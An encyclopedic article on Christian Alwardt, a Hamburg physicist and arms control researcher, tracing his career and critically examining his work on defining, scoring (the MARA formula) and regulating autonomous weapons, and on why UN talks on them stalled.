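# Christian Alwardt: career and work on autonomous weapons and arms control

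## From physics to arms control: education, posts and collaborators

Christian Alwardt is a German physicist who became an arms control researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH). From 2015 to about 2022 he wrote, mostly with co-authors, about uncrewed armed systems that leave less and less to a human operator. His work addresses the practical problem of how states can limit such weapons, and check that others keep to the limits, when much of what matters in the weapon is software and governments disagree about what "autonomous" means.

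IFSH dates from 1971 and chooses its own research topics. Its staff also work closely with the German government and international organisations, according to nonproliferation.eu's profile, *Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg*. Much of that work concerns arms control, meaning limits on weapons or their use that states agree on, intended to make war less likely or less destructive. Preventive arms control sets these limits before anyone develops or fields the weapon. Any such agreement raises the question of verification, or how parties check that others keep it. Verification is harder for dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes, because finding the technology does not prove that it is part of a weapon.

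An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy drone, designed in the 1990s, is close to a pure example. It flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto their source. Since 2014 states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they are called lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Many of the arguments there are about "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that a person understand and effectively control a weapon's use of force. In *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a report to the German parliament, Grünwald and Kehl (2020) give a common version with three conditions. The operator must know enough about the target, the context and the likely effects; a human act must start the attack; and the people who planned it must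 answer for the consequences. The United States prefers the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that less human involvement sometimes makes an attack more precise.

### Counting krypton atoms

Alwardt earned his degree in physics at the University of Hamburg. His two published biographies differ on what else he studied. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Dr Christian Alwardt*, current as of February 2022, lists business administration and international relations. The centre is NATO-linked and based in Kalkar. An earlier, undated page from Hamburg's Research Group Climate Change and Security (CLISEC), *Dr. Christian Alwardt*, lists economics and international relations.

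His diploma thesis dealt with Atom Trap Trace Analysis of krypton isotopes. Isotopes of an element differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so they are hard to separate chemically. The technique instead uses the very slightly different frequencies at which they absorb light. The experimenter tunes a laser just below the frequency that one isotope absorbs. Because of the Doppler effect, an atom of that isotope flying towards the laser meets the light at a slightly higher frequency and absorbs it, and each photon slows the atom a little. Laser beams from all sides and a magnetic field that grows stronger away from the centre then hold the slowed atom in the middle of a vacuum chamber, an arrangement called a magneto-optical trap. The trapped atom keeps absorbing and re-emitting light, and in the Hamburg apparatus, which Göring (2017) describes in a master's thesis,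 a detector picks up this fluorescence. The laser is not tuned to other isotopes, so their atoms fly past. Krypton in its normal state absorbs only far-ultraviolet light, so experimenters must first raise the atoms to a long-lived excited state in which ordinary lasers can act on them.

The selectivity matters because the isotopes are so rare. Woelk's 2022 Hamburg dissertation on preparing krypton for the trap, *Erzeugung und Monte-Carlo-Simulation von intensiven, rein optisch angeregten metastabilen Krypton-Atomstrahlen*, gives their abundance in atmospheric krypton as about two atoms in every 100 billion for krypton-85 and about nine in ten trillion for krypton-81. In *Atom Trap Trace Analysis*, Lu, Bailey and colleagues reported from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that they had counted single atoms of both isotopes, with no contamination from other isotopes, elements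 or molecules.

Krypton-85 can help reveal secret plutonium production, because reactors produce it along with plutonium, it has very few natural sources, and it escapes when a plant reprocesses spent fuel to extract the plutonium. ZNF's *Krypton-85 for the detection of plutonium production*, from Hamburg's centre for science and peace research, describes an effort to turn the atom trap into a detector for this purpose. Inspectors have lacked a good one, and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme showed how little the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had provided for finding hidden sites. Because a count of atoms does not locate a plant, the Hamburg group also needed weather models to trace a plume of gas back to its source. The group expected that a working instrument alone would not persuade the International Atomic Energy Agency. CLISEC gives the topic of Alwardt's thesis but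 not its purpose, so his own aim may have been purely measurement. Still, he learned physics alongside people working on verification, and on a case where the forbidden activity leaves a trace in the air, which new targeting software in a drone does not.

### A study for parliament, then water

After his studies Alwardt joined a team writing for the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises members of parliament on the likely effects of technologies. TAB had commissioned three outside studies on unmanned military systems, and the team wrote one of them, *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung von unbemannten Systemen* ("State and prospects of the military use of unmanned systems"; Altmann, Alwardt and colleagues, 2013). The team began in November 2007, delivered the final text in September 2008 and published it five years later with the Bundestag's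 permission. The study's six named authors came from experimental physics in Dortmund, international law in Gießen, and IFSH.

Alwardt was one of the four main writers of the chapter on law and arms control. It covers the treaties that might already apply to unmanned weapons, Germany's duty to review new weapons for legality, the rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and how the widespread introduction of unmanned weapons would affect military stability. Altmann and colleagues saw that armed forces planned to arm unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, and eventually to let them aim and fire by themselves. They thought that, except in very simple situations, no machine would be able to tell combatants from non-combatants for at least 20 years, until 2028 or later.

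About 50 countries then produced unmanned aircraft, and Altmann and colleagues also expected armed ones to spread in the same way, with perhaps ten years' delay, unless states agreed on controls. States did not agree on controls, and by 2020 Grünwald and Kehl assumed that at least 30 states had advanced combat drones, compared with only the United States at the start of the century. *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung unbemannter Systeme* (Petermann and Grünwald, 2011), TAB's own final report on the subject, drew on the team's study.

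Alwardt then spent several years working mainly on how climate change affects regional water supplies and whether shortages could lead to conflict. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* places him in the section of CliSAP, Hamburg's climate research cluster, that dealt with climate change, security risks and violent conflict. *Introduction*, Brzoska and Scheffran's overview of this research, describes a field that CliSAP, the CLISEC group and IFSH shared. Michael Brzoska had also co-authored the parliamentary study, so Alwardt had a new subject but some familiar colleagues.

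His doctorate in natural sciences dates from this period. CLISEC lists the dissertation under 2015, at the university's Institute of Geography. Its German title translates as "Development of an aggregated model system for the scenario-based simulation of the water balances of river basins, taking account of climatic and socioeconomic influences".

Alwardt stayed in arms control throughout. CLISEC also lists an address for him at IFSH's Interdisciplinary Research Group on Disarmament, Arms Control and Risk Technologies (IFAR). *Wasser als globale Herausforderung* ("Water as a global challenge"; Alwardt, 2011) appeared both as a CLISEC working paper and as number 17 in IFAR's series. Besides the German Physical Society, he belonged to FONAS, a German association of scientists working on disarmament and international security, and to Young Pugwash Germany, part of the Pugwash movement of scientists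 against nuclear weapons.

### The turn to autonomy

The order of his publications suggests how he came to autonomous weapons, though his motive can only be inferred. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre dates his technology assessments from 2008, the year of the parliamentary study, which already treated machines that choose their own targets as a foreseeable next step. In 2015, the year of his doctorate, he co-wrote a paper proposing MARA, the Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment, a formula that scores a weapon's autonomy and military capability together. A second paper on autonomy followed in 2016. His experience modelling river basins may have influenced MARA's combination of many unlike quantities, but the formula had five authors and the idea may have come from any of them.

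The other four came from related institutes. Marcel Dickow, a physicist by training, and Anja Dahlmann, a political scientist, worked at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, which advises the government and parliament. Dahlmann later became head of IFSH's Berlin office. Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig are political scientists, Sauer at the Bundeswehr University Munich and Schörnig at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. Alwardt wrote the 2016 paper with Martin Krüger, a German officer then at IFSH.

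Parliament returned to the subject in 2017, when the Bundestag's committee for research and technology assessment asked TAB for a report on autonomous weapons. Alwardt wrote one of the three commissioned studies with his IFSH colleagues Lina-Marieke Hilgert, Götz Neuneck and Johanna Polle. Its German title refers to the security implications of these weapons and the possibilities of controlling them. Grünwald and Kehl, who wrote the resulting TAB report 187, call the study an essential basis for their four chapters on existing weapons and development trends, possible missions, the consequences for security, and arms control. This is the clearest documented case of his research reaching legislators. Grünwald and Kehl chose and condensed the material themselves and added their own research, so a given sentence in the report may not reflect Alwardt's view.

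### Two projects at IFSH

Alwardt was a senior researcher in "Arms Control and Emerging Technologies", a larger programme at IFSH that the German Foreign Office began to fund in 2019 to find out how Germany could make cooperative arms control more effective. IFSH's *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* reports a first phase of four years and a renewal to 2026. It lists 42 researchers and support staff, 302 publications and 204 exchanges with policy-makers between 2019 and 2022. These figures measure activity and do not show how much policy changed.

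He also led a smaller project, "Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence as Game Changers?", which ran from October 2019 to January 2021 with funding from the German Foundation for Peace Research. IFSH describes its aim as understanding how software affects warfare, in order to support suitable arms control. The final report, *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz als Game Changer?* (Alwardt and Kühne, 2023), builds on a premise from a chapter he had published in 2019, that arms control can only apply to whatever produces a military capability. For a long time that was hardware. If it is now increasingly software, negotiators need to know what the software can do, and Alwardt and Kühne partly blame the stalled CCW talks on negotiators not knowing this.

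The team compared what governments expected with what the technology could deliver. They analysed 71 official documents and 93 secondary sources from 2014 to 2020 to identify expectations in the United States, China, Russia and Israel. The technical half was harder because reliable information on specialised algorithms was scarce, so they limited it to military information-gathering in the short and medium term. Pandemic restrictions then prevented a planned workshop with outside experts.

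Alwardt and Kühne concluded that software was already a "force multiplier", making existing forces more effective, but was not yet a "game changer" in the short term. They took no position on later developments, most of which they called speculation. Their caution suits the evidence, which came from one military field and stopped in 2020. AI has advanced so far since then that their conclusion is of little use for judging the systems of 2026.

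Their account of the danger has held up better because it does not depend on how capable the software is. They see the main risk in how much control people hand over. When a machine analyses enormous amounts of data in a fraction of a second, a commander cannot check the analysis in the time available and so relies on the machine, even though a human formally decides.

### Later post and main publications

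Alwardt was still a senior researcher at IFSH in February 2022, according to his latest dated biography. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre adds that he sat on expert committees, spoke to the media and advised ministries, without naming them. By 2026, IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* no longer listed him as a participant in the programme. The 2023 report describes work that had ended two years earlier, so its date does not show where he worked in 2023.

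His main publications, by date:

- **2008, in print 2013:** the study of unmanned military systems for the German parliament, with Altmann and colleagues.
- **2011:** the working paper on water as a global challenge.
- **2015:** the dissertation on river basins; the MARA paper, with Dickow, Dahlmann, Sauer and Schörnig.
- **2016:** *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, with Krüger, an IFAR discussion paper.
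- **2017:** the commissioned study behind TAB report 187, with Hilgert, Neuneck and Polle.
- **2018:** an overview of debates about the use of drones, by Weber, Rinke and Alwardt, in *Dr. Seltsam, oder wie ich lernte, die Drohne zu lieben*, whose title plays on the film *Dr. Strangelove*.
- **2018 and 2021:** articles on the stalled talks and the security case for regulation.
- **2019:** a chapter in German on unmanned systems and export control.
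- **2021:** *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, a chapter for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre.
- **2023:** the final report of the "Game Changers" project, with Sylvia Kühne.

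## How to define and measure autonomy in a weapon

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on how much a human operator still does. In a well-known version from 2012, Human Rights Watch described the operator as "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only on command, "on the loop" if the operator can override it, and "out of the loop" if it selects and attacks targets with no human input. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey proposed five levels, from a person picking every target to a program picking and attacking targets by itself.

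Alwardt and Krüger (2016) objected in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* that such scales do not distinguish a machine that works entirely on its own from one that only carries out instructions programmed in advance. Both can run without an operator, so a definition based on human control alone puts them in the same class. They wanted to call the first autonomous and the second automatic. They thought this mattered for diplomacy, because states can hardly control something if they do not agree on what it is.

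### Two schemes for classifying weapons

Alwardt and Krüger took a way of separating the two from Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns had written that automatic systems, such as household appliances, work in structured and predictable surroundings, while autonomous ones can function in open and changing surroundings. The first scheme therefore combines four degrees of human control with two kinds of environment:

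| Human control | Predictable environment | Unpredictable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Total | human-operated | human-operated |
| Partial | partially automatic | partially autonomous |
| Supervised | human-supervised automatic | human-supervised autonomous |
| None | automatic | autonomous |

This gives seven levels, since a machine under total control is "human-operated" anywhere. Many earlier models had put supervision and no control in the same category, on the assumption that people supervise machines badly in practice. Alwardt and Krüger kept supervision separate because diplomats in Geneva were discussing that kind of oversight.

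The scheme does not fully solve the original problem because it does not measure the machine's own abilities. A landmine in an unpredictable place carries out its one decision without human input, so it is autonomous under a literal reading of the definition, although it only does what its maker built it to do.

The second scheme adds one. It places each weapon in a three-dimensional space with these axes:

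- System intelligence, from 1 to 7. A weapon at level 1 has something like a simple on-off sensor. At level 4 it can assess simple situations that change, and at level 7 it can assess any complex situation as a human operator would, by learning for itself.
- Loss of human control, from 1 to 4: total control, partial control, supervision with the power to override or abort, and no control over when or how the weapon acts.
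- Complexity of the environment, from 1 to 4: static operation on a battlefield with a fixed perimeter, mobile operation on a battlefield, a contested environment, and a civil environment.

Alwardt and Krüger placed four weapons in the space, using estimated values. The Reaper is an American armed drone with a remote pilot. Phalanx is a radar-guided ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles by itself once the crew sets it to automatic mode.

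| Weapon | Intelligence | Loss of control | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 4 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Phalanx | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cruise missile | 3 | 1 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Anti-personnel mine | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The cruise missile gets a 1 for control, although nobody steers it, because Alwardt and Krüger count actions that people fix in advance as total control. A mine's single action is also fixed in advance, yet the mine gets a 4. The best justification for the difference is probably timing, since whoever launches a cruise missile has chosen what it will hit and roughly when, whereas a mine is set off by its victim.

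The mine's score for environment is harder to defend. A minefield is a static battlefield weapon when soldiers lay it, but a mine can stay active for more than ten years, and by then the battlefield may be a farm or a footpath. Alwardt and Krüger classify weapons by their intended environment, which partly justifies the score. But they gave the Reaper and the cruise missile a range of values, and they should have given the mine one too, from 1 to 4.

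Alwardt and Krüger hoped to mark out regions of the space where using a weapon may break the law, such as when an unintelligent system acts on its own in a complex civil environment. With the corrected score of 1 for intelligence, 4 for lost control and 4 for environment, a mine falls in that region. The printed score puts the mine outside it, even though many states have already banned the weapon by treaty.

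Alwardt and Krüger called their scales a first attempt. They doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between automatic and autonomous weapons, because the differences lie mainly in source code and software settings.

### MARA: one number for each weapon

Two months earlier, Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015) had instead treated autonomy as a matter of degree in *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, and called an either-or choice between "automatic" and "autonomous" obsolete. Alwardt was an author of both papers, so within one winter he had put his name to dropping a distinction whose absence was the other paper's starting point. Both papers end with graded scales, so they differ less than this suggests, but he had evidently not settled on one view.

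MARA measures risk, which Dickow and colleagues define as the loss of human control combined with military power. They wanted governments to compare many weapons and then agree on a score above which a weapon is too risky to field. An assessor gives the weapon a score from 1 to 10 on each of fourteen characteristics, in five groups:

- Physical: range, time it can stay active without maintenance, speed.
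- Armament: range of its weapons, radius within which they kill, number of effective shots before rearming.
- Human relevance: actual human control, from 1 for a pilot in full control to 10 for no control.
- Information processing: how much of its surroundings the sensors cover, how many kinds of sensor it has, how well it interacts with its environment when navigating, and how abstract its mission goals can be. A weapon that needs a person to mark the target with a laser gets a 2 for abstraction, and one that sets strategic priorities among targets gets a 10.
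- Exposure to hacking: the distance from which an attacker could reach its communication links, how widely these broadcast, and how weak their encryption is.

The formula adds the fourteen scores and then adds three of them again:

MARA = S + n × A

Here S is the sum of all fourteen scores, at most 140, and A is the sum of the scores for human control, interaction with the environment and abstraction of mission goals, at most 30. The weight n is a whole number. Its recommended value is 1, which makes the three autonomy scores count double and the maximum total 170.

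The Reaper has 17 points for its physical characteristics, 13 for armament, 2 for human control, 14 for information processing and 19 for exposure, so S is 65. Its three autonomy scores are 2, 3 and 2, so A is 7. The total is 72, or 42% of 170.

Dickow and colleagues compared it with UCLASS, a carrier-based drone that the US Navy was then planning. They imagined a future version that picks and ranks its own targets while a person keeps only a veto. S rises to 87 and A to 20, which gives 107, or 63%. Range, speed and armament barely differ. Of the 35 points between the two drones, 32 come from human control and information processing, including the extra weight, so the formula works as intended in this comparison.

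These are the results for all eleven cases with n = 1:

| System | S | A | Total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS (projected) | 87 | 20 | 107 | 63% |
| Swarm of 50 robot insects (hypothetical) | 76 | 25 | 101 | 59% |
| Single robot insect (hypothetical) | 67 | 23 | 90 | 53% |
| Eurofighter, a crewed fighter jet | 76 | 7 | 83 | 49% |
| Swarm of 10 armed boats with CARACaS control | 64 | 17 | 81 | 48% |
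| Harpy, the radar-hunting drone | 65 | 15 | 80 | 47% |
| Reaper | 65 | 7 | 72 | 42% |
| Guardium, an Israeli ground vehicle | 60 | 10 | 70 | 41% |
| Single armed boat with CARACaS control | 55 | 11 | 66 | 39% |
| Phalanx | 48 | 13 | 61 | 36% |
| Anti-personnel mine | 30 | 12 | 42 | 25% |

Dickow and colleagues suggested that any weapon at 50% or more deserves a closer look, and called this threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary". Only UCLASS and the robot insects reach it. They considered the threshold plausible because no armed force had fielded either system, which fitted the common view that autonomous weapons did not exist yet.

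That argument is weak. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, hold that a definition should not settle in advance whether the thing it defines exists. They criticise an older British definition for doing this. It required a machine to understand higher-level intent, which allowed Britain to state that it had no autonomous weapons. The 50% line has a similar effect because Harpy falls below it, even though Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, which Dickow and colleagues themselves quote.

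### Testing the formula

Phalanx's ranking is the most awkward result. The system fires by itself, and Dickow and colleagues give it 9 out of 10 for lost human control, but it ranks below the Reaper, which has a remote pilot, and the Eurofighter, which has a pilot on board.

A larger weight n does not bring Phalanx up to the threshold of half the maximum score. The threshold is 70 + 15n, and Phalanx gets 48 + 13n. It stays below the threshold for every n because both its base score (48 of 140) and its autonomy scores (13 of 30) are under half. Harpy gets 65 + 15n, so it is always five points short. A larger n does improve the ranking, as Phalanx overtakes the Reaper at n = 3, by 87 points to 86, and the Eurofighter at n = 5.

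With no extra weight, the Eurofighter would reach 54% and cross the threshold, and Harpy and the Reaper would tie at 65 points. So the choice of n determines whether a crewed jet looks too autonomous to field. The paper justifies some extra weight on the grounds that autonomy is crucial, but doesn't explain why that weight should be 1.

A more serious problem is that the formula adds its scores together, so a short range or a small warhead can offset the absence of a human decision. With n = 1, human control accounts for 20 of the 170 possible points, while exposure to hacking accounts for 30. The radio link through which a pilot controls a drone counts against the drone. The Reaper gets a full 10 because its satellite link reaches so far, while Phalanx gets a 1 because its connections are wired. An enemy might take over the Reaper's link, which is a real risk, but that link also keeps a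 person in charge.

Guardium shows how far low scores on some criteria can offset a high score on another. Its manufacturer advertised it as fully autonomous, but Dickow and colleagues sensibly discounted this and assumed that a person still controlled its weapons, which gave it a score of 3 for human control. If that score were 10 and the others stayed the same, the total would be 84, or 49%, so an armed vehicle with no human control would still fall below the threshold for a closer look. A vehicle that finds its own targets would probably earn one more point for navigation or mission goals, enough to reach the threshold, but a threshold for autonomy should not depend on that point.

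Dickow and colleagues answer some of these objections. They never meant MARA to measure autonomy alone, so a gun with a very short range can reasonably get a low score even if it fires by itself. They included the mine and the Eurofighter as test cases from outside the debate, said that the Eurofighter's score has no real significance, and warned that the mine's low score does not make it harmless. Many of the inputs are estimates because armed forces keep the details secret, and Dickow's team invited others to enter better data.

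This is a reasonable defence of the Phalanx result but a weaker one of the threshold, which they describe as a place to "draw the line" for autonomy. Their check on the method was also undemanding. They found the ranking plausible because it matched the general impression of how technically sophisticated each weapon is, but the mine shows that sophistication is different from risk.

The paper also contains small errors, though none changes which weapons cross the line. Its summary refers to fifteen characteristics, but the text and the formula include only fourteen. The paper gives the half-marks as 90 points for n = 1 and 105 for n = 2, which would be correct for fifteen characteristics; for fourteen, they are 85 and 100. The missing characteristic may be "debugging", the hours developers spent testing the weapon's software, which a footnote suggests adding later. The mine is scored zero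 on three scales that begin at 1, and one table lists it at 27.71%, although 42 of 170 is 24.7%.

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) surveys ways of quantifying autonomy and finds none that an outsider can apply by watching a system in the field. MARA has the same limit, because an observer can time a drone and estimate its range but cannot see whether the machine or a distant operator chose the target.

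### From scoring weapons to judging uses

By 2021 Alwardt had given up on agreeing on definitions first. In *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021), he called the search for an internationally agreed definition of "autonomy" and "human control" seemingly hopeless. He cited MARA and the paper with Krüger as useful groundwork but did not propose a score or a threshold, and he wrote that it was still unclear how to calculate a weapon's military potential.

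Alwardt was too pessimistic about definitions, at least in part. Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements at the UN talks in October 2025. By December the UN's expert group had provisional wording that described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the next draft as a "workable and principled definition". In September 2026 the group adopted a final report that characterises these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

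The agreed wording does not distinguish between automatic and autonomous. It follows what specialists call the functional view, in which the only criterion is whether a machine has taken over selecting and attacking targets. Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a teaching unit that draws on the work of MARA's co-author Frank Sauer, says that "automation" would be an equally good name. The agreed definition is therefore close to the kind that Alwardt and Krüger had found insufficient.

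It is also very broad. The chair of the expert group called it a working characterisation and, according to a United Nations transcript, explained that it depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. A weapon still counts if people give it only a class of targets and it selects within that class. Lundgren and Wood quote the text as covering systems that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. They object that this includes many weapons built only to hit objects, since the debris can kill people below. On that reading, the definition very likely covers Phalanx, tenth of eleven in MARA.

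Lundgren and Wood therefore propose a short basic definition. Users can then specify, as needed, the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, and whether the targets are people or objects. This keeps separate the qualities that MARA adds together. But the definition still describes weapons rather than uses, and a broad class of weapons will have both acceptable and unacceptable uses.

Alwardt's 2021 proposal starts with the uses. He suggests describing a possible deployment by four factors:

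- the technical capabilities of the weapon, including its software and supporting infrastructure
- the operational context, above all the aim of the operation
- the complexity of the environment
- the level of human control

Negotiators would consider whether the combination of factors raises legal, ethical or security problems. Three of the factors closely resemble the three axes of 2016. The operational context is new and includes what the weapon is supposed to do, which neither the axes nor MARA had covered.

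Phalanx has the same MARA score, 36%, on the open sea and beside a busy airport. At sea, it fires at missiles that are seconds away from a crewed ship. Its task is narrow, few civilians are nearby, and the crew might die waiting for a slower human decision. Using the gun in automatic mode beside the airport would be alarming, because it cannot tell friend from foe and classifies targets by simple patterns such as speed and course.

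Alwardt gives the example of a weapon with simple sensors and little computing power that has to find and kill enemies in a city, with nobody operating or monitoring it. He asks, without answering, whether this combination is a problem and what rule would prevent it. It seems clearly to be a problem, because a weapon with such poor sensors could not distinguish fighters from residents, which humanitarian law requires.

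Assessment becomes difficult when only some of the factors are bad, for example if the sensors are excellent, or if one person supervises forty such weapons at once. Alwardt says that assessors should weight the factors against one another but does not say how, so the problem that MARA handled crudely with its n remains. Diplomats have at least begun to work through cases in this way. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops at the expert group's last session in 2026, where delegates could discuss realistic scenarios for using autonomous weapons and the legal questions each raises.

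## Why the talks stalled, and the case for arguing from security

When states began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, many experts hoped for a ban before anyone fielded them. In *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen*, Alwardt and Polle (2018) tried to explain why four years of talks had achieved little. Delegations from about three-quarters of the CCW's members had attended informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. In 2015 states had seemed to agree on rejecting weapons that decide by themselves to use force against people, but at later meetings that position no longer had general support.

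Alwardt and Polle mainly blame gaps in knowledge. States had no agreed definition of autonomy, and some governments had begun to avoid the term "autonomous weapon" in their strategy papers, perhaps to escape public protest. Delegates also understood the technology poorly. Some wanted to start with the weapons' military characteristics, but others replied that this was hardly possible for weapons that did not exist. Armed forces, governments and campaigners had widely differing expectations, mostly with no research behind them. Nobody could say how much of a weapon's ability to form its own picture of a battlefield would come from software and how much from sensors, so it was unclear what to limit.

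The last gap was in security, where few governments had thought hard about arms races, regional stability or the risk that a crisis escalates. The CCW was poorly suited to these questions because its mandate is mainly to check whether weapons comply with humanitarian law. No other international forum was responsible for them.

Alwardt and Polle also held the common view that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. That view was doubtful even in 2018, because it required counting loitering munitions such as Harpy as only partly autonomous. By 2021 Alwardt accepted that whether such weapons exist depends on how one reads the definition. According to Fersen's *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (2026), the Red Cross counts air defences and systems that protect tanks from incoming projectiles as autonomous weapons long in service, and many of them follow simple fixed rules without any AI. GIGA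 (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, reports autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who know of some independent strikes by armed drones but no widespread rollout. Autonomous weapons therefore exist, though how common they are is unclear.

Jaff (2026) reported in *UN einigen sich auf Definition von »Killerrobotern«* that the expert group agreed on a definition in September 2026. Two months later the CCW's members still could not even agree to negotiate, which suggests that the missing definition had not been the main obstacle. Alwardt and Polle had partly foreseen this. They left the analysis of states' motives to others, but they suspected that some states avoided the security debate to keep their military and economic options open, and they did not expect better arguments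 to end such blockades directly.

### The argument of 2021

Alwardt returned to those motives with Niklas Schörnig, one of his co-authors on MARA, in a 2021 article for the *Zeitschrift für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, a German journal of peace research. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Legal and ethical arguments have persuaded some states but not the leading military powers.
2. Automation speeds up war, and speed is a large part of its appeal to armed forces.
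3. Speed feeds arms races and makes crises harder to control.
4. This harms every state, whatever its view of law or ethics, and it happens even where no weapon is fully autonomous.
5. Campaigners should therefore argue from security.

Alwardt and Schörnig answer the legal argument with a dilemma. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break the law. If autonomous weapons cannot comply with humanitarian law, that rule excludes them and a new ban may be unnecessary. If they pass the check, the legal objection disappears. But each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and a treaty could give them all the same standard, so the dilemma does not show that a treaty is unnecessary. Alwardt and Schörnig make a stronger point when they argue that the legal argument relies on a forecast.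 Better sensors and software may disprove the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, and for some uses, such as one submarine hunting another, the claim hardly matters.

The main ethical argument is that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity. Alwardt and Schörnig note that critics seldom attacked landmines on this ground, though a mine also kills without anyone deciding at that moment. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer looked at the same stalled talks and wanted campaigners to put dignity first. They had a good reason, which is that the dignity argument does not depend on how well the machine works, so even a perfectly accurate weapon would be wrong. But the argument hardly applies to a machine that only shoots at missiles or only advises a general.

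The claim about speed starts with radio commands, which can take several seconds to reach a remotely piloted drone and which an enemy may jam. Armed forces that want to use drones against a capable opponent therefore have to automate more. Once one side can decide faster, the other has a reason to automate too, and even a rumour that it is falling behind may be reason enough. In a crisis, commanders then depend on a machine's assessment of the situation, which they have no time to check, and they may misread what the other side's machines are doing.

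Altmann and Sauer had already made this case in 2017, as Alwardt and Schörnig acknowledge. Alwardt and Schörnig's advice on strategy is newer, as is their emphasis on acceleration in general, including by software that doesn't fire weapons. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, and they give no case in which automated weapons caused an escalation. Automation could also calm some crises, since a crew whose ship can defend itself at the last second has less reason to shoot first.

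The argument is weakest in moving from speed to common harm. If rival states all expect an arms race to end level, each would be better off with limits, and verification can address the remaining problem of cheating. But a state that expects to stay ahead may prefer the race. Alwardt and Schörnig answer that no lead lasts, because software spreads easily and other states and armed groups will catch up. They are probably right in the long run, but a government would still have to give up an advantage it has now to avoid a danger that may arrive under its successors. They hope that states can relearn the logic of arms control from the Cold War, but the first major limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles came in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly equal.

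### The quarrel with the campaigners

Alwardt and Schörnig credit the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that grew from 7 organisations to 165 by August 2020, with getting autonomous weapons onto the international agenda. They criticise it for sticking to the humanitarian arguments that had worked against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and for neglecting security arguments when they were needed. Blinding lasers were an easy case because they had hardly any military value. By their count, only 30 states supported the call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

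This criticism fits poorly with what Alwardt had published three years earlier. In 2018 he and Polle wrote that warnings of arms races and faster wars came mainly from civil-society groups, and cited a letter the Campaign published in 2015 and another by 116 AI and robotics experts in 2017. So campaigners had already used the security argument, and the leading powers had not changed their positions. Perhaps the letters only asserted the danger, and a detailed analysis of stability would be more persuasive to defence ministries. If so, the problem was how campaigners made the security argument, and the case for putting security first is weaker than the 2021 article suggests.

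Alwardt and Schörnig also acknowledge a drawback of the new strategy. Taking states' security interests seriously means accepting that some uses of these weapons make military sense. A complete ban, though desirable, may then be unachievable for now, and campaigners would have to settle for restrictions or put far more work into verification.

By 2026 many campaigners had accepted something similar without changing their main arguments. Human Rights Watch's statement to the expert group that September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework. Jaff describes the same talks as a negotiation over red lines for particular systems, with a general ban not under discussion.

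### Is "meaningful human control" a workable rule?

Many delegates hoped to avoid the problem of definition by requiring meaningful human control over every use of force. Alwardt and Schörnig thought this only moved the problem, since states would have to define "meaningful" instead of "autonomy". They also doubted that armed forces have such control today. They cited Merel Ekelhof's study of a bombing mission, in which the jet's pilot typically does not confirm the target by eye and is not involved in much of the work of finding and assessing it. They did not believe armed forces would return to human speed where machines already react faster. They feared states would either reject the concept as too radical or undermine its meaning.

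Sauer defends it, arguing that no single standard of control can fit every situation, and that a ship under missile attack needs a different one from a drone over a city. He also thinks the idea that people must be able to control their weapons is becoming a norm that states could build on. Ekelhof's pilot example is less of a problem for his position than it seems, because a rule can cover the whole chain of people who find, approve and attack a target. The worry about meaning is harder to answer, because a standard that varies with the situation restrains nobody unless it clearly rules some things out.

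Germany's recent policy is a good test of this. Alwardt has published no known comment on it or on the other events of 2026 discussed below, so the conclusions drawn from them are not his.

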